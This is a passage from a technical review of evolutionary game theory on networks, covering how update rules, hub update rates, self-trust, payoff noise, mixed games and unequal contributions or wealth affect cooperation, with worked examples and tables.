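Maciejewski and colleagues describe a row of three equally fit agents. Under birth-death updating, all three are equally likely to reproduce, but the newcomer replaces the middle agent with probability 2/3 and each end agent with probability 1/6. Under death-birth updating, all three are equally likely to die, but the middle agent produces the newcomer with probability 2/3 and each end agent does so with probability 1/6.

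These probabilities determine how often a new strategy takes over. For death-birth updating, let m be the chance of takeover if only the middle agent has the new strategy, e the chance if only one end has it, and p the chance if the middle and one end have it. Leaving out steps that change nothing,

m = (2/3)p

e = (1/3)p

p = 2/3 + (1/3)e

The first equation holds because the middle agent passes on its strategy twice as often as it dies. An agent at the end dies twice as often as it passes on its strategy. In the third case, the remaining end adopts the new strategy twice as often as the middle agent loses it. The solution is p = 3/4, m = 1/2 and e = 1/4. The same method gives the other rows of this table:

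| Update rule | New strategy starts in the middle | New strategy starts at an end |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Pick a random link, and copy in a random direction | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Death-birth | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs*, Antal, Redner and Sood found that a mutant's chance of taking over is proportional to its number of neighbours, k, if death comes first (death-birth updating), and to 1/k if birth comes first (birth-death updating). If each step starts from a random link, the mutant's position makes no difference. On a star with ten leaves, the hub's strategy has a 50% chance of taking over under death-birth updating but only about a 1% chance under birth-death updating.

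Santos and colleagues' explanation for cooperation on scale-free networks requires hubs to convert their neighbours more often than their neighbours convert them. The Fermi rule, like death-birth updating, first picks an agent to reconsider its strategy and then a neighbour for it to copy, which gives hubs this advantage even when payoffs are equal. Birth-death updating puts hubs at a disadvantage because it first picks an agent to reproduce and then a neighbour for it to replace. A hub whose ten neighbours have no other links would need ten times a neighbour's fitness to reproduce as often as they replace it.

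Influential hubs also have a drawback, because they can increase the role of chance. Antal and colleagues studied mutants with a fixed fitness advantage and found that under death-birth updating, an uneven network behaves like a smaller population. Its effective size is N/v, where v is again the average squared degree divided by the square of the mean degree. The earlier example, with 90 agents of degree two and ten of degree 22, behaves like a population of about 31. This fits the finding of Li and colleagues that selection weakens as degrees become more unequal. Under birth-death updating, the effective size remains N.

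### Hubs that seldom change

In the models so far, hubs and leaves reconsider their strategies equally often. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (Meng, Cornelius and colleagues, 2024) gives each agent its own update rate. It uses death-birth updating, averaged payoffs and weak selection, and compares networks of about 100 agents averaging six neighbours each.

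When all agents updated at the same rate, scale-free networks had the highest critical benefit-to-cost ratio and lattices the lowest. When each agent updated at rate 1/k, where k is its number of neighbours, the order reversed, and the critical ratio for scale-free networks was below the mean degree. When the rate was k, so that hubs updated most often, scale-free networks did even worse than with equal rates.

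The formula that Meng and colleagues derived shows how large the effect can be. For two stars with ten leaves each and a link between their hubs, it gives these values:

| Update rate of an agent with k neighbours | Critical ratio |
|---|---|
| 1/k | 1.3 |
| The same for everyone | 2.7 |
| k | 8.2 |

A large ring, where agents have about as many neighbours on average as in the joined stars, has a critical ratio of 2. When agents in the joined stars update at rates of 1/k, the critical ratio approaches 1 as the number of leaves grows. The joined stars can therefore be better or much worse for cooperation than the ring, depending only on how often hubs update.

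Cooperation usually takes over the joined stars in stages. It occupies one hub, spreads to that hub's leaves, reaches the other hub, and then spreads to the remaining leaves. This can fail if a cooperating hub copies a defecting leaf before its other leaves have become cooperators. If hubs rarely update, a cooperating hub's leaves have time to copy it. A defecting hub also keeps its strategy longer, but its leaves become defectors and its payoff falls.

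With equal payoffs, an agent's chance of spreading its strategy to everyone is proportional to its number of links, k, divided by its update rate. If the middle agent in the row of three updates half as often as the ends, its chance rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If it updates twice as often, all three agents have the same chance, as they do when each step starts from a random link. So of the three settings, scale-free networks did worst in the one where hubs had no more influence than leaves.

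Different update rates hardly affected cooperation on regular networks. On large uneven networks, Meng and colleagues found that the critical ratio falls below the mean degree if every individual updates less often than its neighbours with fewer connections. They also wrote an algorithm that searches for the best update rates on a given network. On uneven networks, it slowed the hubs and sped up most of the leaves.

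Meng and colleagues argue that this helps reconcile the simulations of Santos and Pacheco with the exact results of Allen and colleagues, because the copying rule in those simulations already makes hubs slow to change. The rule divides the payoff gap by the larger of the two agents' degrees. At T = 1.5, a hub with ten leaves that earns nothing copies a leaf earning 1.5 with probability 1.5/15, or 10%. When Meng and colleagues instead used death-birth updating with equal rates, the average share of cooperators was lower on uneven networks than on even ones, so the choice of measure cannot explain the whole disagreement.

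### Trusting one's own experience

An agent can also be slow to change because it gives weight to its own results. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes this using θ, the weight an agent gives its own experience (from 0 up to almost 1), and s, the number of randomly chosen neighbours it consults.

The agent scores its current strategy at θ times its own fitness, and each consulted neighbour's strategy at (1 − θ)/s times that neighbour's fitness. It then picks one of these strategies with probability proportional to its score. If θ = 0.4 and s = 3, and everyone is equally fit, the agent keeps its own strategy 40% of the time and copies each of the three neighbours 20% of the time. If one neighbour is 10% fitter than everyone else, the agent copies that neighbour about 21.6% of the time.

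Several familiar rules are special cases. Under death-birth updating, θ is 0 and the agent consults all its neighbours. Under pairwise comparison, θ is 1/2 and it consults one. If everyone uses the same θ and s, then on a large regular network the formula of Wang and colleagues becomes

(b/c)* ≈ k + 2θs(k − 1) / [(1 − θ)(s − 1)]

When each agent has four neighbours, the critical ratio is 4 at θ = 0. At θ = 0.2, it rises to 6 if agents consult all four neighbours and to 7 if they consult only two. At θ = 0.5, it is 12 if they consult all four. If agents give any weight to their own experience and consult only one neighbour, selection never favours cooperation.

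Trust in one's own experience harms cooperation here because it leads agents to compare their own results with their neighbours', as well as comparing their neighbours' results with one another. A cooperator tends to do worse than its neighbour in such a comparison because the neighbour benefits from its cooperation.

In the 2026 paper, Wang lets θ and s differ between agents, again with averaged payoffs and weak selection. In one test, Wang held the total number of consultations fixed and varied who made them. On scale-free networks, the critical ratio fell when hubs consulted more neighbours than leaves did, and rose when leaves consulted more. The worst allocation could make selection favour spite. In another test, θ rose with an agent's degree, fell with it, or was the same for everyone. On scale-free networks, cooperation did best when hubs trusted themselves most, and worst when leaves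 did. The two advantages added up when hubs both consulted more neighbours and trusted themselves more. On regular networks, it made little or no difference which agents got which values.

A high θ also makes an agent slow to change, so these results need not contradict the earlier finding that trust in one's own experience is harmful. With equal payoffs, a hub with θ = 0.9 copies a neighbour in only one update out of ten, so it has much the same influence as a hub that updates a tenth as often. Raising θ for hubs therefore harms cooperation by making them compare themselves with their neighbours, but helps it by making them keep their strategies. Wang's results fit this account. As the hubs' θ rose while the leaves' stayed high, the critical ratio first increased and then decreased. When the average θ was low, cooperation did slightly better if leaves rather than hubs had the higher values.

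Wang presents these results as overturning the view that uneven networks suppress cooperation. But most of the comparisons are between ways of assigning θ and s on the same network, so they show that a good assignment reduces an uneven network's disadvantage. Meng and colleagues provide stronger evidence that an uneven network can support more cooperation than a regular one, because they compare the networks directly.

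Wang also considers agents whose θ depends on their strategy. Selection then favours cooperators whenever they trust their own experience more than defectors trust theirs, almost regardless of the payoffs. Under weak selection, payoffs have little influence, so even a modest difference in θ outweighs them. This would be a powerful way to sustain cooperation, but the model assumes that cooperators are harder to convert without explaining why.

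The number of neighbours consulted can have a different effect in group games. Wang and colleagues found that in the public goods game, consulting fewer neighbours and trusting oneself more can help cooperation if the network has few triangles. By their formula, this benefit is possible only when the population is smaller than about half the square of the degree, which excludes large, sparse networks.

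It also matters which groups the consulted agents come from. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents who each belong to several groups. If each agent belongs to four groups of five and consults four agents from one group, selection favours contributing only when contributions are multiplied by at least 5, at which point contributing is no longer a sacrifice. If agents consult one agent from each of their four groups, the threshold falls to about 3.8.

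### Developers on GitHub

Wang tested the model's predictions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and contribute to one another's projects. Wang used seven days of data to build a network of 464,853 developers with almost two million links. The hubs were the 23,243 developers (5%) with the most collaborators. Wang then examined developers' activity on the following day, 12 February 2025, counting work on other people's projects as cooperation.

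The measure of s counted the direct collaborators whose work a developer visibly looked at, for example by reviewing their code. The measure of θ combined how consistently developers behaved across different owners' projects with how often they rejected outsiders' contributions to their own projects.

| Hub | Average cooperation among its neighbours |
|---|---|
| Looked at no collaborator's work, low θ | 0.327 |
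| Looked at no collaborator's work, high θ | 0.375 |
| Looked at some collaborators' work, low θ | 0.444 |
| Looked at some collaborators' work, high θ | 0.544 |

As in the model, cooperation around hubs fell and then rose as θ increased. But when Wang compared hubs within the same owner's projects and adjusted for their number of collaborators and recent activity, only θ still clearly predicted cooperation. The effect of looking at collaborators' work was too uncertain to separate from the effects of these other factors.

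The results fit the idea that steady hubs support cooperation, but they are weak evidence for the mechanism. The study did not observe developers copying one another's strategies or measure what they gained from contributing. Causation could also run the other way, since maintainers can reject more contributions without running short if the people around them offer plenty. Every developer belonged to the same uneven network, so the study could not test whether a more even one would have had more cooperation.

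### Teaching and learning

Agents can differ in influence even if they all have the same number of neighbours. *Cooperation enhanced by inhomogeneous activity of teaching for evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Szolnoki and Szabó, 2007) placed agents on lattices with four neighbours each. Agents summed their payoffs, with R = 1 and P = S = 0, and revised their strategies using the Fermi rule. Some randomly chosen agents were weak teachers, whose neighbours copied them with a fraction w of the usual probability. Each agent remained a strong or weak teacher throughout.

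Cooperation increased as the share of weak teachers rose from zero, and peaked when they made up about half the population. On a lattice of connected triangles with T = 1.03, defectors died out over part of the range. Cooperation also survived at higher T than in a uniform population. The final share of cooperators was the same whether all teachers were strong or all were weak, because making everyone equally hard to copy only slows the process down.

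Szolnoki and Szabó also tried other differences between agents, using w = 0.1 and reducing half of the agents or links:

| What differed | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|
| How readily others copied an agent, assigned at random | Clear increase |
| How readily an agent copied others, assigned at random | Almost none |
| How readily copying happened on a link, in either direction | Almost none |
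| How readily others copied an agent, in a checkerboard pattern | Increase at low T, decrease at high T |

The second row matches Meng and colleagues' finding that differences in how often agents update matter little on regular networks. Their model used death-birth updating and weak selection, so two quite different models support the same conclusion.

Unequal influence alone doesn't explain the contrast between the first two rows, because both kinds of heterogeneity produce it to the same degree and only one helped cooperation. With equal payoffs and w = 0.1, a strong teacher's strategy is ten times as likely to take over as a weak teacher's. A slow learner's strategy is also ten times as likely to take over as a fast learner's, because slow learners keep a strategy ten times as long. Szolnoki and Szabó looked for a simple mechanism and did not find one. The benefit to cooperation disappeared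 as noise approached zero.

### A limit of one half

The rules so far all involve copying others. Wu, Xu and Wang found in 2005 that the choice among three such rules affected how much cooperation survived. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, proved a limit that applies to a family of these rules. Their models have two strategies and one well-mixed population, in which each agent can have a different payoff function. Agents occasionally switch at random, to cooperation or defection with equal probability, so the share of cooperators has a long-run average.

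Foster and colleagues call a rule extrinsic if agents respond only to current payoffs. A strategy becomes more attractive when its users earn more, and becomes less attractive or stays the same when others earn more. The rule must also have no built-in preference for either strategy. The Moran process and the Fermi rule both qualify. By the theorem, if every defector earns more than every cooperator in every mixed state of the population, cooperators make up at most half of the population on average.

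The proof compares the real process with one where payoffs are equal:

1. Take any mixed state and set everyone's payoff to that of the poorest defector. This raises every cooperator's payoff and raises no defector's. It therefore makes switches to cooperation more likely and switches to defection less likely.
2. With equal payoffs, nothing distinguishes the two strategies except their names. Each must therefore have a long-run average of one half.
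3. Run the two processes side by side. In the equal-payoff process, starting with more cooperators never leads to fewer cooperators later. Because each step of the real process is also less favourable to cooperation, the real process cannot have a higher average in the long run.

The limit holds even when contributing would raise every agent's own payoff. Suppose eight people play a public goods game in which contributions are multiplied by 10 and shared equally. Each unit that a player contributes returns 10/8 = 1.25 to that player, so contributing always raises the player's payoff. If four of them contribute one unit each, everyone receives 5 from the pot, which leaves contributors with a net payoff of 4 and non-contributors with 5. A non-contributor who started to contribute would get 5.25, but a player who only compares payoffs with others sees that non-contributors earn more. With K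 = 1 in the Fermi rule, a contributor who compares itself with a non-contributor stops contributing 73% of the time, while the reverse switch happens 27% of the time.

Copying can therefore prevent cooperation that would benefit everyone who joined in. In the rich club, however, it spread cooperation to people who lost by cooperating. In both cases, agents copy a strategy because high earners use it, regardless of what they would earn from it themselves.

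### Judging by one's own prospects

Under introspection dynamics, an agent compares its current payoff with what it would earn if it switched and everyone else stayed the same. In the example, a non-contributor compares 5 with 5.25 and starts to contribute with probability 56%, and a contributor stops with probability 44%. Without random switches, each player contributes 56% of the time in the long run. If contributions are four units instead of one, the gain from contributing rises from 0.25 to 1, and each player contributes 73% of the time.

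Foster and colleagues also tested aspiration dynamics, where an agent is more likely to switch strategies the further its payoff falls below a target. When contributing raises an agent's payoff, it brings the agent closer to the target and makes switching less likely. They calculated long-run cooperation for groups of two to eight players with unequal contributions, across many combinations of the other settings.

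| Rule | Share of cases above one half when r < N | Share of cases above one half when r > N |
|---|---|---|
| Moran process | 0% | 0% |
| Fermi rule | 0% | 0% |
| Introspection | 0% | 90% |
| Aspiration | 0% | 90% |

In simulations of up to 100 players, introspection still clearly exceeded one half when r was above N, but aspiration did so only slightly.

The first column covers the real dilemma, where r is between 1 and N and each player gets back less from contributing than they put in. No rule in the study brought average cooperation above one half in this range. Considering their own prospects helps players start cooperating when it benefits them, but it does not make them sacrifice anything for the group. Foster and colleagues found the same in groups of eight that mixed copying and introspective players. Enough introspective players could raise cooperation above one half when r exceeded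 N, but they lowered it when r was below N.

The theorem's condition is also very strong. It holds in the standard public goods game because everyone receives the same share of the pot and only contributors pay. It can fail if some players get a higher return than others, since a contributor with a high return may then earn more than a non-contributor with a low one. The condition usually fails on networks. In the star network described earlier, the cooperating hub with five cooperating leaves earns 5, while its defecting leaves earn 1.5. Even on a regular network, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns more than a defector surrounded by defectors. The theorem therefore does not contradict the simulations in which cooperation dominates scale-free networks.

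Introspection would remove the reason that hubs promote cooperation in those simulations. In the donation game, an agent with k neighbours always saves kc by defecting, whatever its neighbours do. If payoffs are summed, c = 1 and K = 10, an introspective agent cooperates about 45% of the time with two neighbours and 10% of the time with 22. In the population of 90 agents with two neighbours and ten with 22, average cooperation is 41.5%, slightly higher than the 40.1% on a regular network where every agent has four. But the hubs, which have the most neighbours to help, mostly defect, so each agent helps about 1.0 neighbours on average, compared with 1.6 on the regular network. Artificial agents that learn from their own rewards are more like these introspective agents than imitators, and people in experiments do not consistently copy their most successful neighbours either.

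## How large the differences are, and where they lie

In several models, cooperation is highest when the differences between agents are moderate. In others, differences of the same size help or hurt cooperation depending on which agents are neighbours or which payoffs vary.

### An intermediate spread of degrees

Most of the studies so far compare regular networks with scale-free ones, with little in between. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, simulated the whole range. They grew networks of 1,000 agents with a mean degree of four, linking each newcomer to two existing agents. A parameter α set how strongly newcomers favoured older agents. At α = 0 age made no difference, and as α rose, the oldest agents received a larger share of the links.

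Agents summed their payoffs and used the Fermi rule. They played a donation game with b − c fixed at 1, so raising b and c together made the dilemma harsher. Cooperators took over only if the degrees had a minimum spread, especially when copying was noisy. With K at about 3.3, cooperators reliably took over in the widest range of games when α was between 0.6 and 0.9.

Beyond that range, cooperation became possible in harsher games but less certain in mild ones. The population still ended up either all cooperating or all defecting, so an average of 50% cooperation on such a network means that about half the runs ended each way. The outcome depended increasingly on the initial strategies of a few hubs. Pinheiro and Hartmann checked this by correlating agents' initial strategies with the final outcome. Where the outcome was uncertain, the initial strategies of agents with more than two thirds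 of the highest degree predicted it well, while those of other agents predicted it poorly.

The best networks still had very unequal degrees. In the limit of large networks, α = 0.5 gives the same power law as the Barabási–Albert method, so the best range lies slightly beyond the networks that Santos and Pacheco used. The result is evidence against extreme inequality of degree, but not evidence for regular networks.

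### The same degrees, linked differently

Networks whose agents have the same degrees can support different amounts of cooperation. Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, started from Barabási–Albert networks of 1,024 agents and swapped the ends of links in a way that preserved every agent's degree. They used the copying rule of Santos and colleagues, with R = 1 and P = S = 0.

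Each network was scored by multiplying the degrees at the two ends of every link, adding up the products, and dividing by the largest total possible with the same degrees. A score near 1 means hubs are linked to one another as much as their degrees allow. The lowest score that could be produced was about 0.3. Cooperation was highest at scores between 0.35 and 0.45 and declined on either side of that range. At T = 1.31, most hubs cooperated at low scores and most defected at high ones.

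This seems to contradict the earlier simulations in which shuffling the links of Barabási–Albert networks broke up links between hubs and reduced cooperation. Both results are possible if cooperation needs some links between hubs, so that cooperating hubs can convert defecting ones, but suffers from too many, because defecting hubs can also convert cooperating ones. In a ten-agent example with T = 1.01, Nath and colleagues calculated that a cooperating hub had about a 21% chance of copying a neighbouring defecting hub if it compared itself with that hub. This chance falls as the defecting hub loses its income, so the example shows how hubs can turn each other into defectors, but not how often they do.

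### Unequal stakes in pairs and in groups

Agents with equal degrees can still play for different stakes. Perc and Szolnoki (2007), in *Social diversity and promotion of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, placed 90,000 agents on a square grid and gave each a fixed factor, with an average of 1. They multiplied all the payoffs in each game by the lower of the two neighbours' factors, so the game remained a prisoner's dilemma. Agents used the Fermi rule with K = 0.1.

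The table covers the largest differences they allowed. The median factors and average stakes follow from their formulas.

| Distribution of factors | Median factor | Average stake in a game | T at which cooperators die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| Exponential | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.28 |
| Power law | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1.34 |

Cooperators could withstand more temptation when the factors were more unequal. Lower average stakes cannot explain this, because they only make payoffs smaller relative to the noise in copying, and equal agents on a grid cannot sustain cooperation much beyond T = 1.1 at any noise level. Perc and Szolnoki argue that agents with high factors act much like hubs and that their low-ranking neighbours follow them.

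Group games gave a different result. In *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?*, Perc (2011) studied the public goods game on square and triangular lattices and on random networks where every agent had the same number of links. Each agent received its share of every pot multiplied by its own factor, and these factors again averaged 1 across agents. On the square lattice, moderate differences drawn from a uniform distribution lowered the minimum multiplication factor r at which cooperators could survive from 3.74 to 2.45. More extreme, exponentially distributed differences lowered it about as much but left fewer cooperators when r was above this minimum. On the random networks, the exponential differences never allowed cooperators to eliminate defectors.

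Perc suggests that the reason is an indirect connection between agents who belong to the same groups without being neighbours. This connection could protect a high-ranking defector. If all four neighbours of a defector on a square lattice have copied it, it earns nothing in a pairwise game with P = 0. In the public goods game, it also belongs to the four groups centred on its neighbours. Those groups include eight agents two steps away, who fill 12 places. If all eight contribute one unit to each group and r = 3, the defector still receives 12 × 3/5 = 7.2, multiplied by its own factor. A defector therefore loses less in group games when its neighbours copy it, and one with a very high factor can remain successful enough for others to copy.

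Perc did not test this explanation separately, and the two studies differ in other ways. In the pairwise model, the factor scaled every payoff, and the lower of the two partners' factors applied to both. In the group model, each agent's factor scaled only what it received, while the cost of contributing stayed the same. The larger differences in the group study also went beyond ordinary inequality, because some agents had negative factors and their payoffs fell when others contributed. At the most extreme settings, cooperators survived even with r below 1, but cooperation and defection were about equally common whatever the value of r, so the game itself had little effect on which strategy agents used.

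### When similar agents are neighbours

Perc and Szolnoki also arranged the factors so that neighbours tended to have similar ones. Cooperation fell quickly as the patches of similar agents grew. With large patches, cooperators could withstand only slightly more temptation to defect than when everyone was equal. They argue that a high-ranking defector can survive if it has strong links to other high-ranking agents, because it no longer depends on the low-ranking followers it has ruined.

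Kargaran, Kaveh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes*, found the opposite. They studied the donation game on rings and square lattices of 100 agents, under death-birth updating and weak selection. Half the sites were rich and half poor. A cooperator on a rich site gave its neighbours a larger benefit than one on a poor site, at the same cost. The table compares a lone cooperator's chance of taking over when rich and poor sites differ as much as possible with its chance when all sites are equal.

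| Arrangement | Ring | Square lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Rich and poor sites in separate regions | About 8% higher | About 4% higher |
| Rich and poor sites alternating | About 5% lower | About 5% lower |

Wealth in Perc and Szolnoki's model is a high factor, which raises what an agent can earn from its own games. In Kargaran and colleagues' model, it is a rich site, which raises what a cooperator gives to others, so a cooperator does best when its neighbours' sites are rich.

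Suppose that cooperators on a ring give each neighbour 10 from a rich site and nothing from a poor one. A cooperator at the edge of a cluster has one cooperating neighbour, and receives 10 only if that neighbour's site is rich. If rich and poor sites alternate, the edge cooperator receives nothing at every second step of the cluster's growth. If they form separate regions, the edge cooperator receives 10 at every step while the cluster grows through the rich region, but the cluster stalls when it reaches the poor one. This fits their finding that populations on large rings with separate regions often remained about half cooperators for a billion steps, even when the average benefit was 8 to 16 times the cost.

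Separation therefore made cooperation more likely to take over eventually, but could also make the takeover extremely slow. The arrangement hardly changed the critical benefit-to-cost ratio at which selection begins to favour cooperators, because under weak selection it affects only the smaller, higher-order terms of the takeover probability. It had more effect on how well cooperators did.

### Strong and weak ties

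An agent's own links can also be unequal. Iwata and Akiyama (2015), in *Heterogeneity of link weight and the evolution of cooperation*, studied a ring of 10,000 agents, each with a strong link of weight 1 + w on one side and a weak link of weight 1 − w on the other. Every agent had the same total link weight, so none had a hub's advantage. Payoffs were R = 1 and P = S = 0, multiplied by the weight of the link, and each agent copied the highest earner among itself and its two neighbours.

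Two local contests explain the results. In one, a pair of cooperators with a strong link between them borders a pair of defectors with a strong link between them. The link between the pairs is weak. The defector at the border earns T(1 − w) from the cooperator beside it. That cooperator earns 1 + w from its partner, so cooperation spreads if

w > (T − 1)/(T + 1).

In the other contest, a cooperator has a strong link to a defector and a weak link to another cooperator, who earns 2. The defector has a defecting neighbour on its other side or a cooperating one across a weak link, and in the arrangement that matters here it earns T(1 + w). The first cooperator keeps cooperating if its cooperating neighbour earns more than the defector, which requires

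w < 2/T − 1.

| T | Cooperation spreads if w is above | Cooperation holds if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1.8 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Strong ties let cooperators support each other, but they also let a defector take more from a cooperator. Ties can be strong enough for that support without giving defectors too much only when T is below about 1.62. At T = 1.2, cooperation was highest for moderate values of w, which meet both conditions. At T = 1.8, slightly unequal links reduced cooperation, but more unequal links raised it above the level with equal links.

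In the earlier example of a regular network, by contrast, steadily strengthening one tie kept lowering the critical ratio under weak selection and death-birth updating. The best amount of inequality therefore depends on both the game and the update rule. In *A Further Analysis of The Role of Heterogeneity in Coevolutionary Spatial Games*, Cardinot, Griffith and O’Riordan (2017) let link weights change along with strategies and found that unequal weights alone did not always promote cooperation.

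### Small random changes to the payoffs

The differences so far last for the whole simulation. Amaral and Javarone studied differences that last for a single interaction. Their model has 10,000 agents on a square lattice, with R = 1, P = 0 and, in the main results, S = 0. Each simulation repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random agent and one of its four neighbours.
2. Work out both agents' payoffs from games with their own neighbours, adding a small random number to some of the entries in the payoff table. These numbers average zero, and a parameter D sets their range.
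3. Let the first agent copy the second with the probability given by the Fermi rule, with K = 0.1.
4. Discard the random numbers and draw new ones next time.

Each population settled for about 10,000 rounds, with cooperation measured over the last 1,000 and averaged over 50 runs. Without random changes, cooperators died out at T = 1.04. These changes mattered mainly for T between 0.9 and 1.15, since elsewhere the average payoffs decided the outcome.

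| Payoffs that vary | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|
| R and P, when both agents make the same choice | Clear increase, and the largest of the three at D = 0.3 |
| T and S, when they make different choices | Small increase at higher T, decrease for T between 0.9 and 1 |
| All four | Clear increase, and the largest of the three when changes are small |

The game in which the decrease occurred was not a prisoner's dilemma, because when T is below 1 and S = 0, an agent facing a cooperator earns more by cooperating, and one facing a defector earns zero either way. In the prisoner's dilemma, all three kinds of change helped cooperators survive at somewhat higher T.

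### Why the changes do not cancel out

Amaral and Javarone show that random payoff changes that average zero should cancel out in a well-mixed population if the chance of copying rises linearly with the payoff gap. Adding 0.1 to the gap then raises the chance by exactly as much as subtracting 0.1 lowers it. Everyone also faces the same mix of strategies, so the population changes on average as if everyone always played the average game. The argument assumes that the random changes are independent of agents' strategies.

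The Fermi rule is nonlinear, so the effects of good and bad luck on copying need not cancel out. Suppose luck is equally likely to raise or lower a payoff gap of 0.1 by 0.3. With K = 0.1, the probability of copying changes from 73% to either 98% or 12%, an average of 55%. Luck therefore makes copying less sensitive to the real difference in payoffs.

In a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, defectors always have the higher expected payoff, so making copying less sensitive to payoff differences slows the decline of cooperators but does not reverse it. On a lattice, a cooperator with several cooperating neighbours can earn more than a nearby defector, while a more isolated cooperator earns less. Changing the sensitivity there affects both how often clusters of cooperators grow and how often they shrink, so it can change the overall level of cooperation.

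The curved rule is essential here because Amaral and Javarone draw new random numbers for every interaction, and a straight-line rule would average them out for any given arrangement of agents, even on a lattice. Their well-mixed simulations still showed slight gains in cooperation, so the cancellation was not exact there either.

The reason changes to R and P help most is less clear. Amaral and Javarone suggest that cooperators in a group can gain further from a lucky payoff because their imitators then cooperate with them, while defectors gain nothing from their imitators. The number of affected games may also matter. Agents with the same strategy tend to be neighbours, so most games on the lattice yield R or P. But at D = 0.3, varying all four payoffs produced less cooperation than varying only R and P, so the amount of randomness cannot be the whole explanation.

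### Mixing different games

Larger differences between games have larger effects. In *Evolutionary mixed games in structured populations*, Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016) had each pair of neighbours play one of two games, chosen at random each time. The games had the same T, but S was ΔS above its average in one and ΔS below it in the other. When the average S was 0, one game was a snowdrift game and the other a prisoner's dilemma.

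When ΔS was below 0.2, the mixture produced the same level of cooperation as the average game on square lattices, random networks and scale-free networks, with summed or averaged payoffs. This fits the small effect Amaral and Javarone found when they varied T and S slightly. With larger ΔS, cooperation rose, by up to almost 30 percentage points on random networks. With averaged payoffs, the gain on scale-free networks peaked at about 15 points. On a square lattice at T = 1.04, where simultaneous updating normally eliminates cooperators, they reappeared for some values of ΔS between 0.2 and 0.6.

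Amaral and colleagues explain this by an asymmetry in the effect of S, the payoff to a cooperator who meets a defector. Where chance produces several games with a high S, cooperators can survive among defectors long enough to form a cluster, and they then earn R from one another. A low S hurts cooperators but gives defectors nothing extra, so it does not help defectors form successful clusters in the same way. In the simulations, cooperators had played the snowdrift game more often than the prisoner's dilemma, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because agents who happened to play the snowdrift game more often were also more likely to remain cooperators.

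The games can also change in response to what agents do. In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, two neighbours who both cooperate play a more valuable game next time, with benefit b₁, and any other pair plays a less valuable one, with benefit b₂. This lowered the critical ratio b₁/c in the donation game but raised it in the snowdrift game and in a two-player public goods game. For two very large stars joined at their hubs, with b₁ − b₂ = c, the critical ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.92 in the donation game and rose from 0.89 to 1.07 in the snowdrift game.

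The payoffs when only one agent cooperates explain the difference:

| Game | Lone cooperator | Defecting partner |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game | −c | b₂ |
| Two-player public goods game | b₂/2 − c | b₂/2 |
| Snowdrift game | b₂ − c | b₂ |

In the donation game, a lower b₂ reduces only the defector's payoff. In the other two games, the cooperator shares the benefit it produces, so a lower b₂ also reduces the cooperator's payoff. A rule that rewards mutual cooperation can therefore make it harder for cooperation to become established.

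### Contributions that agents copy

Agents in a public goods game can also differ in how much they contribute, and the effect depends partly on whether others can copy the amount. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* reviews earlier studies, most of which found that unequal contributions helped cooperation. In some of those studies, a cooperator's age or the number of cooperators in its group determined how much it contributed. In the paper's own model, agents copy the amount along with the strategy.

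When everyone contributes something, small contributors behave like defectors towards large ones. Suppose five agents play with r = 4. Each unit contributed returns 4/5 = 0.8 to the contributor. An agent who contributes 0.5 instead of 2 saves 1.5 and loses 1.2 in returns, a net gain of 0.3. Neighbours who contribute 2 and 0.5 differ in payoff by as much as a cooperator who contributes 1.5 and a defector would in the same positions. At low r, small contributors therefore displace large ones.

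The presence of defectors can reverse this. On a square lattice where all cooperators contribute the same amount, the size of the contribution matters because larger contributions make payoff gaps larger relative to the noise in copying. Cooperators survive most easily when they contribute about 0.4:

| Contribution of every cooperator | Lowest r at which cooperators survive |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 4.3 |
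| 1 | About 4.58 |
| 2 | About 4.8 |

In a mixed population at r = 4.77, agents who contributed 2 died out when surrounded only by defectors, but survived beside agents who contributed 0.5. They were in the same position against those neighbours as cooperators contributing 1.5, who can survive at a lower r than cooperators contributing 2. They replaced small contributors while defectors replaced them, which reduced the total number of cooperators.

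The harm depends on the lattice. On a triangular lattice, where an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, larger contributions made survival easier. Large contributors then displaced small ones without reducing cooperation below the best level achievable with equal contributions.

Whether unequal contributions appear to help or harm cooperation also depends on which uniform population they are compared with. On the square lattice with r below 5, mixing contributions of 0.5, 1 and 2 produced more cooperators than having every cooperator contribute 2, but fewer than having every cooperator contribute 0.5.

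## Unequal wealth and productivity

Most of the agents described so far ignore what their partners did in the past. When the same agents meet repeatedly, each can stop contributing if the others do, and this threat can sustain cooperation, a mechanism called direct reciprocity. An agent's wealth limits how much it can give the others, and so how much they lose if it stops. The agents in this section receive different resources from the start, unlike hubs, which became rich through their network position.

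### When it pays to keep contributing

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies a repeated public goods game with n agents. In every round, agent i receives an endowment eᵢ and decides how much of it to contribute. The standard rules apply, except that each agent's contribution is multiplied by that agent's own productivity rᵢ, which lies between 1 and n. After each round, another follows with probability δ.

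Suppose that everyone contributes everything until someone fails to, after which nobody ever contributes again. Two quantities determine whether agent i will keep contributing:

- **The others' yield to i:** Yᵢ = (1/n) × the sum of rⱼeⱼ over all other agents j.
- **The net cost to i of contributing:** Cᵢ = (1 − rᵢ/n)eᵢ.

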